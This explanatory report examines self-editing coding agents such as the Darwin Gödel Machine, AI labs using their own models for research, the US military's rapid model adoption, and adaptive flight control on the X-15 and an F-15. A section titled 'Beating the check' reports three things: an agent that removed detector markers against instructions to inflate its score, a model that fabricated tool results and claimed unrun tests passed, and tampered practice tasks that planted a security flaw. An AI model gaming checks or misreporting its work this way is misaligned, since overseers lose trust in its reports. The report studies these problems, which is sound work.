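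The DGM usually shows its diagnosing model a failed task, and it is natural to assume that the resulting edit addresses that failure. Rong He tested this with the project's public logs. Because the program draws the failed task at random, the logs contain a ready-made experiment. If the failure guides the edit, the new agent should solve that task more often than it solves the parent's other failed tasks. For each edit, the measure is

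d = Y(e) − average of Y over the parent's other failures

where e is the failed task that the diagnosing model saw, and Y is 1 if the new agent solves a task and 0 if it doesn't. An agent that solves e and one in ten of the other failures has a d of 0.9.

Of 145 suitable edits, 12 (8.3%) repaired the task whose failure had been diagnosed, whereas chance would have produced about 16. The repair rate for the parent agents' other failures was 11.6%. This difference could easily be due to chance, but the test would probably have detected an advantage of eight percentage points or more for the diagnosed tasks. In one run, three different failures led to the same proposal, to let the agent edit a range of lines.

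The feedback can still be useful. The DGM's instructions ask for general improvements, and an edit that removes a cause common to all the failures would help the other tasks just as much, giving a d of about zero. But the average edit brought little improvement of any kind. On SWE-bench, a typical DGM edit repaired about 7 of 58 tasks and broke about 6 others, and the average change in score was 1.1 percentage points.

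Selection could account for the rest of the rise. Rong He simulated the three SWE-bench runs with edits whose true effect averaged zero, so that some helped and some harmed, and applied the DGM's own rules for keeping agents and choosing parents:

| Run | Best score observed | Median best score in simulation (5th to 95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|
| DGM | 0.50 | 0.51 (0.37–0.65) |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 0.39 | 0.44 (0.31–0.59) |
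| No archive | 0.23 | 0.24 (0.23–0.27) |

The simulation took its noise and its spread of edit effects from the same runs, so a close match was likely. It shows that selecting the best agents from a mix of good and bad edits would be enough to produce these scores, but something else may also have contributed. The logs are evidence against one other explanation, that better agents make better edits, because the gain from an edit did not grow with the quality of the parent agent. However, agents that edited themselves produced working successors more often, which gave the selection process more candidates.

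In a controlled experiment, Rong He had small language models revise their own instructions after a failure. Qwen3-4B repaired the failure 20 percentage points more often when it received feedback about that failure than when it received feedback about a similar one. Phi-4-mini's gain was 7 points and not significant. But repairing the failure often did not improve performance on new questions. When the original instructions were sound, repairs tended to lower the overall score, mostly because the model rewrote the line that controlled the length and format of its answers. The edits generalised best when many failures had one identifiable cause.

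### Searching without a score, and with better evidence

If the failed tasks contribute so little, an agent might not need them. *SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026) removed the tasks and their scores from the search. Its agent reads records of earlier editing sessions, including the commands that failed and the checks it ran, and then edits its own code. Each new version replaces the last without having to pass a benchmark. The team ran two parallel lines for ten generations with a pair of models from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, and again with a pair from DeepSeek's V4 family. They tested the final agents only after the search ended.

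The average score of the two lines was higher than the starting agent's on all three benchmarks with both model families. The largest gain was on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks, where one GPT agent improved from 43.8% to 55.1%. Other gains were small, and one DeepSeek agent got slightly worse on a multilingual benchmark. Searches that used benchmark scores did about as well but cost more. The DeepSeek search cost $4.03, compared with $7.90 and $8.59 for two conventional searches.

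Yang and colleagues also tested two variants of the search, one without the records and one in which the starting agent made every edit. With DeepSeek, both variants averaged 83.8% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 86.7% for the full method and 81.7% for the starting agent. The full method's lead over the variants is three or four tasks out of 120, so it is plausible but unproven that the records help.

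Their starting agent was a modified version of the DGM's published code, which helps to explain why a search without scores works. A bare file-editing program has some obvious gaps, and an agent will run into them whenever it uses the program. In the GPT search, both lines soon gave themselves exact-text replacement and viewing by line number, the same tools that the DGM had found a year earlier. Better language models also matter a great deal. With the newer models, the starting agent solved 75.0% to 81.7% of its SWE-bench sample before any self-editing, compared with the 50.0% that the DGM reached after two weeks of self-editing.

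Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, instead gave the editor more evidence. Their system builds on the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which Ren and colleagues describe as a successor to the DGM that guides its search by the success of all of an agent's descendants. The Mendel machine can prepare an edit in three ways. It can show the editor one failed task, as the DGM does. It can show one agent's attempts at two tasks, at least one of them a failure, to reveal a recurring weakness. Or it can show two agents' attempts at the same task, so that one can adopt what worked for the other.

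The argument for comparison is that it narrows the list of suspects. In the team's model, the chance that an edit fixes something is

p = s × (share of the suspected parts that are really faulty)

where s is the chance that the editor repairs a fault once it has found it. Suppose that a task depends on four parts of the scaffold and one is broken. After a single failure, all four are suspects, so if s is 0.8 the chance of a repair is 20%. If a second failed task shares only two of those parts, one of them the broken one, the suspects fall to two and the chance rises to 40%. The proof assumes that the two failures really have a common cause. The accompanying simulations take the size of the advantage as an input, so they can't tell us whether a language model would make the inference.

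Even so, the Polyglot score rose from 50.8% to 93.3% with the frozen model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the same scaffold reached 96.9% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. These scores don't show whether the improvement came from the comparisons guiding the edits or, again, mostly from selection. Applying Rong He's measure to the Mendel machine's logs could distinguish the two.

### Beating the check

Selection keeps any agent that scores well, including one that has interfered with the scoring. Zhang and colleagues found a clear case when they gave the DGM the different goal of evolving an agent that no longer made up tool use. In long sessions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out an imaginary use of a tool and its results. In one example, it reported that six tests had passed when it had run none.

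To detect the fault, the researchers had the agent's code write markers into its log whenever a tool really ran. A checking function then looked for the same markers in the model's ordinary text, which would mean the model was imitating a tool. One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 by legitimate means, such as deleting the invented output. Another scored 2.0 after two edits. It had removed the code that wrote the markers, despite being told to leave them alone, so the function found no markers even though the fault remained.

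Zhang and colleagues hid the checking function from the agents in this experiment, and report that agents gamed the score more often when they could see it. Hiding it helped but didn't prevent this case, because part of the detector was inside the code that the agent could edit. Judged by score alone, the cheating agent would have been the most attractive parent in the archive. The researchers noticed the problem because they had recorded every edit and could compare the agent's behaviour with its score.

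An agent can also lose a safe habit without interfering with any check, if its tasks don't reward that habit. Some researchers call this kind of drift misevolution. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark doesn't measure safety, repeated self-editing could make a small fault worse with each generation. Roesner and Kohno (2026) write in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* that earlier papers on the subject described a wide range of threats but included few experiments.

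Roesner and Kohno tested one threat, a benchmark that an attacker has tampered with, on the DGM, Hyperagents and the Self-Improving Coding Agent. The attacker could influence the practice tasks but had no access to the agent's code or its language model. In the clearest case, Hyperagents running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 evolved instructions that often switched off a standard security check. Later, on ordinary tasks that gave no hint of the flaw, the agent wrote web-access code that did not verify the server's identity.

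The attack often failed. It did not work with some flaws and some models, and it worked on the DGM only after the researchers changed one of the system's internal prompts. The original prompt instructs the diagnosing model to propose general improvements and avoid fixes for particular tasks, which seems to have given the DGM some protection. Roesner and Kohno also tried to remove the flaw by evolving contaminated agents further on clean tasks and on general security tasks, but it sometimes persisted in both cases. An armed force would therefore need to treat the benchmark as part of its supply chain and protect the practice tasks as well as the source code.

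### From the sandbox to military software

All of these experiments ran in sandboxes, isolated computing environments with limits on time and network access. Zhang and colleagues did not release the DGM's agents into real software projects. The experiment closest to a vehicle involved the simulated four-legged robot, which had two tasks to learn.

The tasks also came with correct answers to check against, in the form of tests for programming exercises and an expert's marks for graded mathematics solutions. Some military software can be checked in a similar way. An agent could probably improve a program that converts maintenance records from one format to another overnight, because each conversion is either right or wrong. But for software that classifies unfamiliar radars, there are no known correct answers for the signals that matter most.

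Where good tests exist, the archive helps with approval. It stores every version with its edits and score, so a test authority could pick one version, freeze it and examine it like any other software. The authority would have to check individual tasks as well as the total score, because a typical DGM edit raised the score slightly by repairing seven tasks and breaking six. In a system already in service, those six would be functions that commanders had reason to rely on. A regression test would detect the losses if it covered those functions. Rong He found that automatic screening for such losses helped in some settings but not in others.

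Falling costs will probably make this harder. A DGM run took two weeks in 2025, and a year later SelfSearch produced ten generations in each of two lines for about four dollars. Military trials have not become cheaper nearly as fast, so a developer could soon offer far more new versions than a test range could handle. *Hyperagents* similarly warns that self-modifying systems may change faster than people can audit them.

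An archive does not help if the agent changes in the middle of a job. Ren and colleagues describe Live-SWE-agent as the first software agent to change itself continuously while it works, mainly by building new tools. Its published results also come from software-repair tasks. If a military planning system worked the same way, the version that carried out a mission would not exist until the mission had begun.

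## AI companies that use their models to build the next ones, and the armed forces that buy them

A language model can help to build a better successor without changing itself, unlike the coding agents that rewrite their own scaffolds. Engineers can have it write training code, speed up the calculations used in training or run experiments, and then use the results to train a new model. A customer sees no change until the supplier offers the next version.

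### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) is a clear example, and ASI-ARCH followed its evolutionary pattern. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how it works. An engineer supplies instructions, a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores each new version. AlphaEvolve then uses language models to change earlier programs and keeps only the best correct results. To keep the programs varied, it can evolve several populations separately or keep the best program of each type, such as the best short one and the best long one.

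*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) summarises two results from Google's use of AlphaEvolve on its own infrastructure. The first was a rule for Borg, the system that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. The rule rates how well each machine suits a job, and it recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. The second was a rule for a kernel, a small program that performs one heavily used calculation on a chip. This kernel multiplies very large tables of numbers during the training of Gemini, Google's language model, and has to divide them into tiles. AlphaEvolve's rule for choosing the tiles made the kernel 23% faster on average. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so Gemini helped to shorten the training of its successors.

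The kernel is only one part of training, however. If it took up 5% of the total time, for example, making it 23% faster would shorten training by about 0.9%. Such gains are also limited. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out that a kernel already running at 50% efficiency can at most double in speed.

Both tasks suited AlphaEvolve because a computer can quickly check the answer and measure the saving. People have more to do when the goal is harder to express as a score. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes mathematical projects in which experts spent many months finding hidden constraints and adjusting the scoring to guide AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions.

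### How much of the research the models do

AI companies now publish figures on how much of their research their models do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) has the newest figures, which cover the months up to October. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives Anthropic's figures up to August.

| Company | What it measured | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Success of agents working alone on tasks that would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% (March 2026) | 46% (October 2026) |
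| OpenAI | The same for tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% (March 2026) | 35% (October 2026) |
| Anthropic | Share of AI research and development that its model Claude "leads" | Under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |

The two companies' percentages are not comparable. OpenAI estimates how often agents succeed at the tasks its staff give them. Anthropic classifies its research work on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, Claude "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, where Claude at least collaborates, and none was at AL5.

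Both companies were also measuring themselves. Anthropic used Slack messages and other internal records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026), the company acknowledged that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky.

OpenAI's overall figures combine tasks with very different success rates. Its agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), also reports 29% for building the environments in which models are trained and evaluated. OpenAI warned that staff may have given agents different tasks as the models improved, which would affect the trend. Its researchers mostly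 credited people with the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, two of its recent models, although one said an agent had suggested important ideas.

An elevenfold increase in agents' work at OpenAI has so far accompanied at most a small acceleration in AI progress. iXBT reports that agents' working time there rose from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the usual measure of progress, combines many benchmarks into one score. On OpenAI's internal version, leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. The benefits of the extra work may take time to appear.

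Similarly, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report said AI had made its research significantly faster, but the company did not believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). One reason, as with the faster kernel, is a bottleneck elsewhere in the work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) reports that Claude writes about 80% of the company's code and that human review of that code has become the bottleneck.

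Outside checks are scarce. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave recent models an open-ended research problem, which was to invent a training technique as good as one that researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the published technique's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The result is early and uses only one technique for comparison, but it tests the inventive part of research, which the companies' own figures barely cover. The companies' internal evidence can also be thin. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, found in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that most of the relevant tests had become too easy for an earlier Anthropic model, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff to judge that the model could not easily replace its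 entry-level researchers.

### Does the loop sustain itself?

Even if models make research faster, the effect could fade from one generation to the next. Cunningham and colleagues examine when it would not. They define self-sustaining acceleration as progress that keeps speeding up without any growth in staff, computing power or other outside inputs. In simplified notation, it requires

r × p × k > 1

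Here r is the long-run percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from 1% more research effort. Algorithmic efficiency rises when a model needs less computing to reach a given level of ability. The second factor, p, is the proportional increase in research effort from one more ECI point. The third, k, is the number of ECI points gained when algorithmic efficiency is multiplied by e (about 2.72).

For r, they assume that efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, so r is 1. For k, they use the historical relationship between computing and ECI scores, which gives about 6.5. The loop therefore sustains itself if p exceeds 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

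The actual gain seems to be smaller. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, whereas studies from early 2025 had found no clear benefit from AI. Leading Claude models gained 16 points over roughly this period, so p is about ln(4)/16, or 0.087, a gain of 9% per point. The whole product is then about 0.56. If researchers became 10% more productive, their algorithms would become about 10% more efficient, and the resulting models would make research a further 5.5% more productive. The next round would add about 3%, and later gains would shrink towards zero.

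The conclusion depends heavily on uncertain inputs. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a lower one would put the loop further below the threshold. But one estimate they list has algorithmic efficiency improving tenfold a year. With the other inputs unchanged, that would make r about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7% per point, below the estimated 9%. Research effort may also be growing faster than they assume, which would lower r and raise the threshold again. The 9% is an average over more than a year, and they believe the gain per point has been rising. The calculation is therefore weak evidence that the loop was not self-sustaining in 2025 and early 2026, and provides little evidence about 2027.

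It would also be hard to tell from the pace of releases alone whether self-amplification had begun. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), which models the same loop, concludes that it can begin before progress visibly speeds up, and that progress can be rapid without it. The frequency and size of the changes matter more to a customer than their cause.

### Thirty days from release

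The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration renamed the Department of War, has chosen to adopt new commercial models quickly. In a memorandum of 9 January 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, the Secretary of War told the department's Chief Digital and AI Office to agree a delivery schedule with suppliers that "enables the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release" (Department of War, 2026). The department is to make this ability a primary criterion when it buys models in future. Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) contrasts this target with the 18 months that Microsoft needed to make GPT-4 available in its top-secret government cloud.

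Users reach the models mainly through GenAI.mil, a platform that opened in December 2025 with a government version of Gemini. It added versions of ChatGPT and Grok on 1 September 2026, according to the Air Force Personnel Center (2026). The Department of War (2026) reports that more than 1.6 million people used the platform in its first six months and deployed hundreds of thousands of agents on it. Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, told Congress that his office, the Chief Digital and AI Office, could now award some contracts in as little as 45 days, where they had once taken years.

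Many GenAI.mil agents do office work, such as searching the US legal code. Agent Network, announced on 25 June 2026 according to MeriTalk, is closer to combat. Its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds, according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The Pacific, Southern and European Commands are partners in the programme. It builds on work by Lumbra, a newer company, and by Palantir, whose software underpins the Maven Smart System. Stanley testified that Maven and a related data platform had helped US forces strike more than 13,000 targets in Operation Epic Fury, a 2026 campaign during which Iran attacked data centres in the Gulf.

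The department said that Agent Network does not select or strike targets autonomously, and promised to test it rigorously. The January memorandum had described a wider scope, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to attacking it. Even if a commander makes every decision, the agents affect which options the commander sees, so a change in the underlying model can change the decision.

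### What to test again

A supplier can replace the model in a military AI system without anyone in the armed forces editing the system. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, distinguish the model, the agent built around it, and the deployed system of several agents and their operators. Changing the model can affect all three. Suppose one agent summarises reports and another sends anything described as "possible" to an analyst. If a new model writes "launcher" where the old one wrote "possible launcher", the analyst may never see the report. Testing the new model alone would not reveal the problem, and its summaries might score higher for clarity.

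The buyer could test more selectively if it knew what the supplier had changed. But agents now write much of the supplier's code, and its reviewers are struggling to keep up. OpenAI's success rates were also low in two areas that matter to customers, training and evaluation environments and the code that runs a finished model. A model could learn a bad habit in a faulty training environment, much as a coding agent picked up a security flaw from Roesner and Kohno's tampered practice tasks, and a faulty evaluation could then miss it. Changes to the code that runs a finished model could alter its behaviour even if its weights and name stayed the same. OpenAI's staff presumably correct most of the failures, but a customer cannot easily check.

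According to Anthropic's monitoring figures, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August 2026. An automatic monitor checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 of more than a billion that month. A separate system reviewed the agents' activity afterwards and passed about 50 cases a week to people. These checks can stop an agent from doing something dangerous inside the company, but they do not test whether the resulting model still works in a targeting system.

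The department also has little time for testing. If three suppliers each released a new model every two months, the department would receive one about every three weeks, and with a 30-day limit it would often be testing two at once.

### How fast is fast enough?

There are good reasons to update quickly, because a frozen model goes out of date and keeps its known faults until someone replaces it. If an enemy found a way to mislead Agent Network by planting instructions in documents that its agents read, commanders would be exposed to the attack for as long as they used the old model. The memorandum calls for updates that arrive faster than an enemy can adapt.

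This argument is much stronger against long delays than short ones. At Epoch AI's rate of 14 ECI points a year, a model that arrives 18 months late is 21 points behind, which is more than the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. A three-month delay puts it 3.5 points behind, and a 30-day delay about 1.2. Most of the benefit therefore comes from ending the very long delays. Cutting a delay from three months to one gains just over two points of general ability but removes two-thirds of the time for testing. Urgent repairs are an exception, but a repair may arrive in a new model along with many unrelated changes. The Darwin Gödel Machine's edits typically broke almost as many tasks as they repaired, which suggests that accepting such a model for the repair alone is risky.

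The memorandum also weakens some of the safeguards that would make fast updates less risky. It lists test and evaluation among the possible "blockers" to remove, and creates a board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute. It states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", alignment being how closely a model's behaviour matches what people intend. The metrics it requires include deployment speed, usage and effect on missions. Tracking the effect on missions might eventually reveal that an update had made something worse, but only after commanders had used it.

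The 30-day rule leaves some room for caution, because it requires suppliers to make rapid deployment possible but doesn't explicitly oblige every unit to switch at once. The department could move agents that search regulations to a new model within the month, and keep Agent Network on the version it had tested until the new one had passed the same trials. Suppliers would then have to keep older versions running, and commanders would have to accept them even though the memorandum says the department cannot work with models that are "months or years old".

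## Aircraft that adjust their own flight control: the X-15 and NASA's F-15

An adaptive controller changes its own settings in flight, so a military unit cannot delay a change it distrusts. It can delay a new language model by keeping the old one for a while, because someone has to install the replacement.

Aircraft designers wanted self-adjusting controllers because air density affects how an aircraft responds. Moving the tail by one degree turns a fast aircraft sharply at low altitude but hardly at all at the edge of space. In her lecture slides, the control engineer Hovakimyan traces the problem to the early 1950s, when autopilots had to cover a wide range of altitudes and speeds and no fixed gain (the strength of the controller's response to unwanted motion) suited them all. Engineers could either prepare a table of gains in advance, called gain scheduling, or build a controller that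 finds suitable gains by itself.

### One unknown number

The simplest example describes the aircraft with a single number x, such as the rate at which its nose is pitching up. It changes according to

x′ = θx + u

where x′ is the rate of change of x, u is the control input and θ is a number that the designer doesn't know. If θ is positive, a small disturbance grows unless the controller opposes it. The designer wants the aircraft to behave like a reference model,

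m′ = −m + r

in which r is the pilot's command and m moves smoothly towards it. With θ known, the control u = −θx − x + r would produce exactly this behaviour. The controller has only an estimate, θ̂, so it uses

u = −θ̂x − x + r

and corrects the estimate as it goes, using the tracking error e = x − m:

θ̂′ = γex

Here γ sets the speed of learning. If x is positive and above the model's value, the controller's correction has been too weak, so θ̂ rises.

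To show that this works, subtract the model's equation from the aircraft's, which gives e′ = −e − (θ̂ − θ)x. Then combine the two errors into one quantity:

V = e²/2 + (θ̂ − θ)²/(2γ)

V is never negative, and it is zero only when the tracking error and the error in the estimate are both zero. Its rate of change is

V′ = e·e′ + (θ̂ − θ)·θ̂′/γ = −e² − (θ̂ − θ)ex + (θ̂ − θ)ex = −e²

The designer chose the update rule so that the last two terms cancel. V therefore never rises, so both errors stay within limits set by V's starting value. For ordinary bounded commands, e also shrinks to zero. Lavretsky's lecture course *Adaptive Control* (2024) covers both tools used here, Lyapunov's direct method for the limits on the errors and Barbalat's lemma for the convergence of e to zero.

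The proof does not show that θ̂ ever reaches θ. Suppose that θ is 2, γ is 3, the estimate starts at 0, and the pilot commands zero after a gust has set x to 1. In the exact solution, x rises to about 1.15 and then falls to zero as intended, but the estimate settles at 3, or at 4 if γ is 8. The update stops once x is zero because there is no motion left to learn from. A tester who used the estimate to determine the aircraft's properties would get the wrong answer, even though the aircraft was flying well.

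### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes that θ is constant, that the control acts without delay and has no upper limit, and that the equation describes everything that matters. A real aircraft meets none of these conditions exactly.

If θ changes, V′ gains an extra term, −(θ̂ − θ)θ′/γ, which can outweigh −e² and make V rise. An actuator limit can do more harm. In the example above, suppose u must stay between −1 and 1. When x is 1, the aircraft's own instability pushes x away from zero with a strength of 2, and the controller can push back with a strength of only 1, so x grows without bound. The update rule keeps raising θ̂, although a stronger command can no longer have any effect.

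Small sensor errors combined with a delay cause a slower instability. When the pilot commands zero and the model is at rest, the update rule becomes θ̂′ = γx², which is never negative. Noise keeps the measured x away from zero, so θ̂ slowly rises for as long as the system is on. With a delay of a tenth of a second and θ equal to zero, any fixed gain above about 15.7 produces growing oscillations, although a high gain is harmless in the ideal equation.

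Charles Rohrs, Lena Valavani, Michael Athans and Gunter Stein made this problem famous in a 1985 paper. They took adaptive controllers with stability proofs and simulated them on a simple plant with added fast dynamics that the designs ignored. The controllers could become unstable when the command contained a rapid oscillation, or when a small disturbance persisted and the gains drifted. Later designs often limit the range of the estimates or stop learning when the error is small, but these precautions also depend on assumptions.

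### The X-15's gain changer

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that NASA and the US Air Force flew 199 times between 1959 and 1968. A B-52 bomber released it at about 45,000 feet, and it reached altitudes of up to 354,200 feet, where there is almost no air for the tail to push against. Only the third of the three aircraft built had the MH-96, an adaptive control system from Honeywell. The system first flew in December 1961, before most of the theory of stable adaptive control existed.

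The MH-96 did not estimate an unknown number. As Thompson and Welsh, in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, explain, it kept the gain as high as possible without making the control loop oscillate:

1. A filter picked out vibration near the frequency at which the loop would start to oscillate.
2. A circuit compared the strength of this vibration with a fixed reference.
3. Motors raised the gain if the vibration was weaker than the reference and lowered it if it was stronger.

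The critical gain is the gain at which oscillation begins. It is high in thin air, where the tail has little effect, and drops quickly during re-entry.

The MH-96 did much of what its designers had hoped. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) records only two lasting failures in 65 flights. The designers had not needed accurate aerodynamic data in advance, and the system damped the aircraft's swings during re-entry earlier than the fixed-gain system did. In a simulator, it kept the aircraft flyable even when engineers changed the aircraft's stability so much that a pilot could not have flown it unaided.

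Pilots rated the two systems about equally in most other phases of flight. Thompson and Welsh pointed out that fixed-gain dampers had been satisfactory beyond Mach 6 and questioned whether the operational aircraft that already used adaptive control needed it.

Adaptation also hid faults, because if one of the two channels failed, the other increased its gain to compensate. NASA counts ten component failures over the programme, of which pilots noticed one. This compensation helps during a flight, but it leaves the pilot with little idea of how much reserve remains.

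The gain changer could also set the gain wrongly. Turbulence, electrical noise and vigorous stick movements added vibration at the frequency it monitored, so it reduced the gain too far. This rarely mattered, because the aircraft handled acceptably even at the lowest gain. Setting the gain too high was more dangerous. This could happen when a large, slow signal saturated the electronics and masked the vibration, so that the gain climbed past its critical value.

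At such a gain, the system could command faster movement than the tail could deliver. The tail then lagged, and its corrections came so late that they reinforced the swing they were meant to stop. The larger swing produced another command for full-speed movement, so the oscillation sustained itself, which engineers call a limit cycle. The same tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, so using all their movement for one left none for the other. NASA reports that this had made the aircraft briefly uncontrollable in roll on two flights.

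### 15 November 1967

Major Michael Adams was to take the third X-15 to about 250,000 feet on its 65th flight and carry out several experiments. One used a moving probe in a pod on the right wingtip. NASA (2015) notes that the probe had flown on an X-15 before without trouble, but only at lower altitudes. The probe's motor was an ordinary commercial part, and the designers did not know that it contained a high-voltage component.

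*The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* (Barshi, Statler and Orr) reconstructs the flight to the second. One minute after release, at about 90,000 feet, the motor began to arc and sent electrical noise through the aircraft for nearly three minutes. The noise reached the gain changer, which lowered the gains.

Low gains would have made little difference in thicker air. But the MH-96 also used the average gain to control the small rockets that steered the aircraft above the atmosphere. It armed them when the gain rose to 90% of its range and disarmed them when the gain fell to 60%. According to Thompson and Welsh, the rockets were therefore off for nearly all of the flight above the atmosphere, and nothing in the cockpit showed this. By bad luck, the MH-96 had just rearmed them each time Adams was due to perform a manoeuvre, so the aircraft responded when he tested it.

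Adams saw warning lights for the flight computer and the instruments, and reported them 21 seconds after the arcing began. Soon afterwards he switched his main attitude display to a special mode for one of the experiments. The display had no label to show which mode it was in. By then the nose was drifting to the right. When he took over the steering rockets with a separate stick, he moved it as a pilot would if the display were in its normal mode, which turned the aircraft further off course.

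The ground controller told Adams he was in "real good shape". Thirty-six seconds later, Adams reported a spin. The aircraft had turned sideways to its path at about 240,000 feet, while travelling at nearly five times the speed of sound.

Adams's large stick movements and the rapid rotation masked the vibration that the gain changer monitored, so all the gains rose to their maximum. A safety circuit designed to detect a failed gyroscope also reacted to the rotation and switched off the yaw damping. The aircraft stopped spinning at about 120,000 feet and entered an inverted dive. As the air thickened, the pitch gain should have dropped, but large signals kept it high. The tail surfaces began to swing back and forth through 20 degrees at their maximum speed of 26 degrees per second. Adams no longer had effective control of pitch or roll. The aircraft broke up 17 seconds after the oscillation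 began, killing Adams.

*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the crash as the first and only flight accident to kill the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

### Where the blame lay

According to NASA's summary, the accident board found that Adams had let the aircraft turn off course through distraction, a misread display and possibly vertigo, and that the MH-96 adaptive system had then caused the break-up. Barshi and colleagues put more weight on decisions by management, which had not required anyone to test the probe's motor under high-altitude conditions, and by ground control, which let the mission continue after clear signs of malfunction. They think ground control could very likely have saved the aircraft by abandoning the mission at that point. They found no evidence that disorientation affected Adams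 during the climb or the experiments.

In both accounts, the MH-96 produced the final oscillation. The oscillation would probably not have occurred if Adams had switched the system off when he took manual control, as the procedure required. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) concentrates on how the electrical, control and instrument failures combined. By then, each X-15 had a different instrument panel and slightly different emergency procedures, and NASA says that engineers had added many modifications without clearly understanding how they might interact.

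Thompson and Welsh write that the MH-96 worked as designed, which is the most uncomfortable finding for anyone who approves such systems. They add that its designers had not considered this combination of conditions and pilot response. The probe had flown safely at lower altitudes. The MH-96 had completed 64 flights on this aircraft, and its tendency to oscillate at high gain was known and seemed tolerable. None of this experience covered a noisy motor, an unlabelled display and a saturated gain changer on the same flight.

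Orr told NASA that designers who relied on simulation alone might have missed the oscillation. His team also used describing-function analysis, a pencil-and-paper method that engineers already had in the 1960s. The method approximates how a nonlinear component, such as an actuator with a speed limit, changes a regular wave, and then calculates whether an oscillation of some size could sustain itself.

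### Replaying the accident

*Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010) examines what a controller with a stability proof would have done on that flight. The controller combines scheduled gains with an adaptive part and allows for the limit on how far a control surface can move.

*Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program*, a 2008 conference paper by Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, describes an earlier version of the experiment. They simulated the aircraft and the MH-96, and represented the electrical fault as an 80% loss of effectiveness in the right tail surface. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, left the planned path near its highest point and began to spin while the adaptive gains oscillated. Unlike the real aircraft, it never came out of the spin. With the new controller, it survived the same fault and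 completed the manoeuvre.

The new update rule addresses the limited-actuator problem from the scalar example. The controller calculates how much of the tracking error comes from a control surface reaching its limit, subtracts that part, and adjusts its gains using only the rest, so it doesn't keep raising them when a stronger command can't help.

The simulation in Dydek and colleagues' 2008 paper does not support their conclusion that every X-15 flight would have ended safely with modern controllers. The 80% loss is an assumption, whereas the flight records show noise that lowered the gains and kept the steering rockets off. The simulated pilot is a conventional automatic controller that follows the planned path, so it cannot misread a display. Dydek and colleagues worked from the radio transcript because they believed no recorded flight data was available, although in 1970 Thompson and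 Welsh had published traces from the flight.

The proof also covers a limit on how far a control surface can move, set at 30 degrees either way, but in this accident the real tail had reached the limit on how fast it could move. The new design may still be much better than the MH-96, but the simulation shows only that it copes with a sudden loss of control effectiveness, the kind of change its designers built it to handle.

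An authority that receives such a proof should therefore ask for its assumptions in units that a test team can measure. The assumptions include how quickly the aircraft may change, how far and how fast each actuator moves, and how long signals take to reach it. The team can then test up to those limits and somewhat beyond them. The authority would still need other ways to check the displays, procedures and added equipment that the equations leave out.

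### A neural network in an F-15

In the 2000s, NASA tested a neural network as the adaptive part of a flight controller. Its Intelligent Flight Control System flew on a heavily modified F-15 fighter with canards, small wings ahead of the main ones. A conventional controller calculated commands from a model of the undamaged aircraft. The network added corrections when the aircraft didn't respond as the model predicted, and its weights changed during the flight.

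Engineers used software to simulate damage on a healthy aircraft, so the crew could switch the fault off. In one test, they locked one side of the horizontal tail in place. In another, they changed how the canards moved to make the aircraft less stable in pitch.

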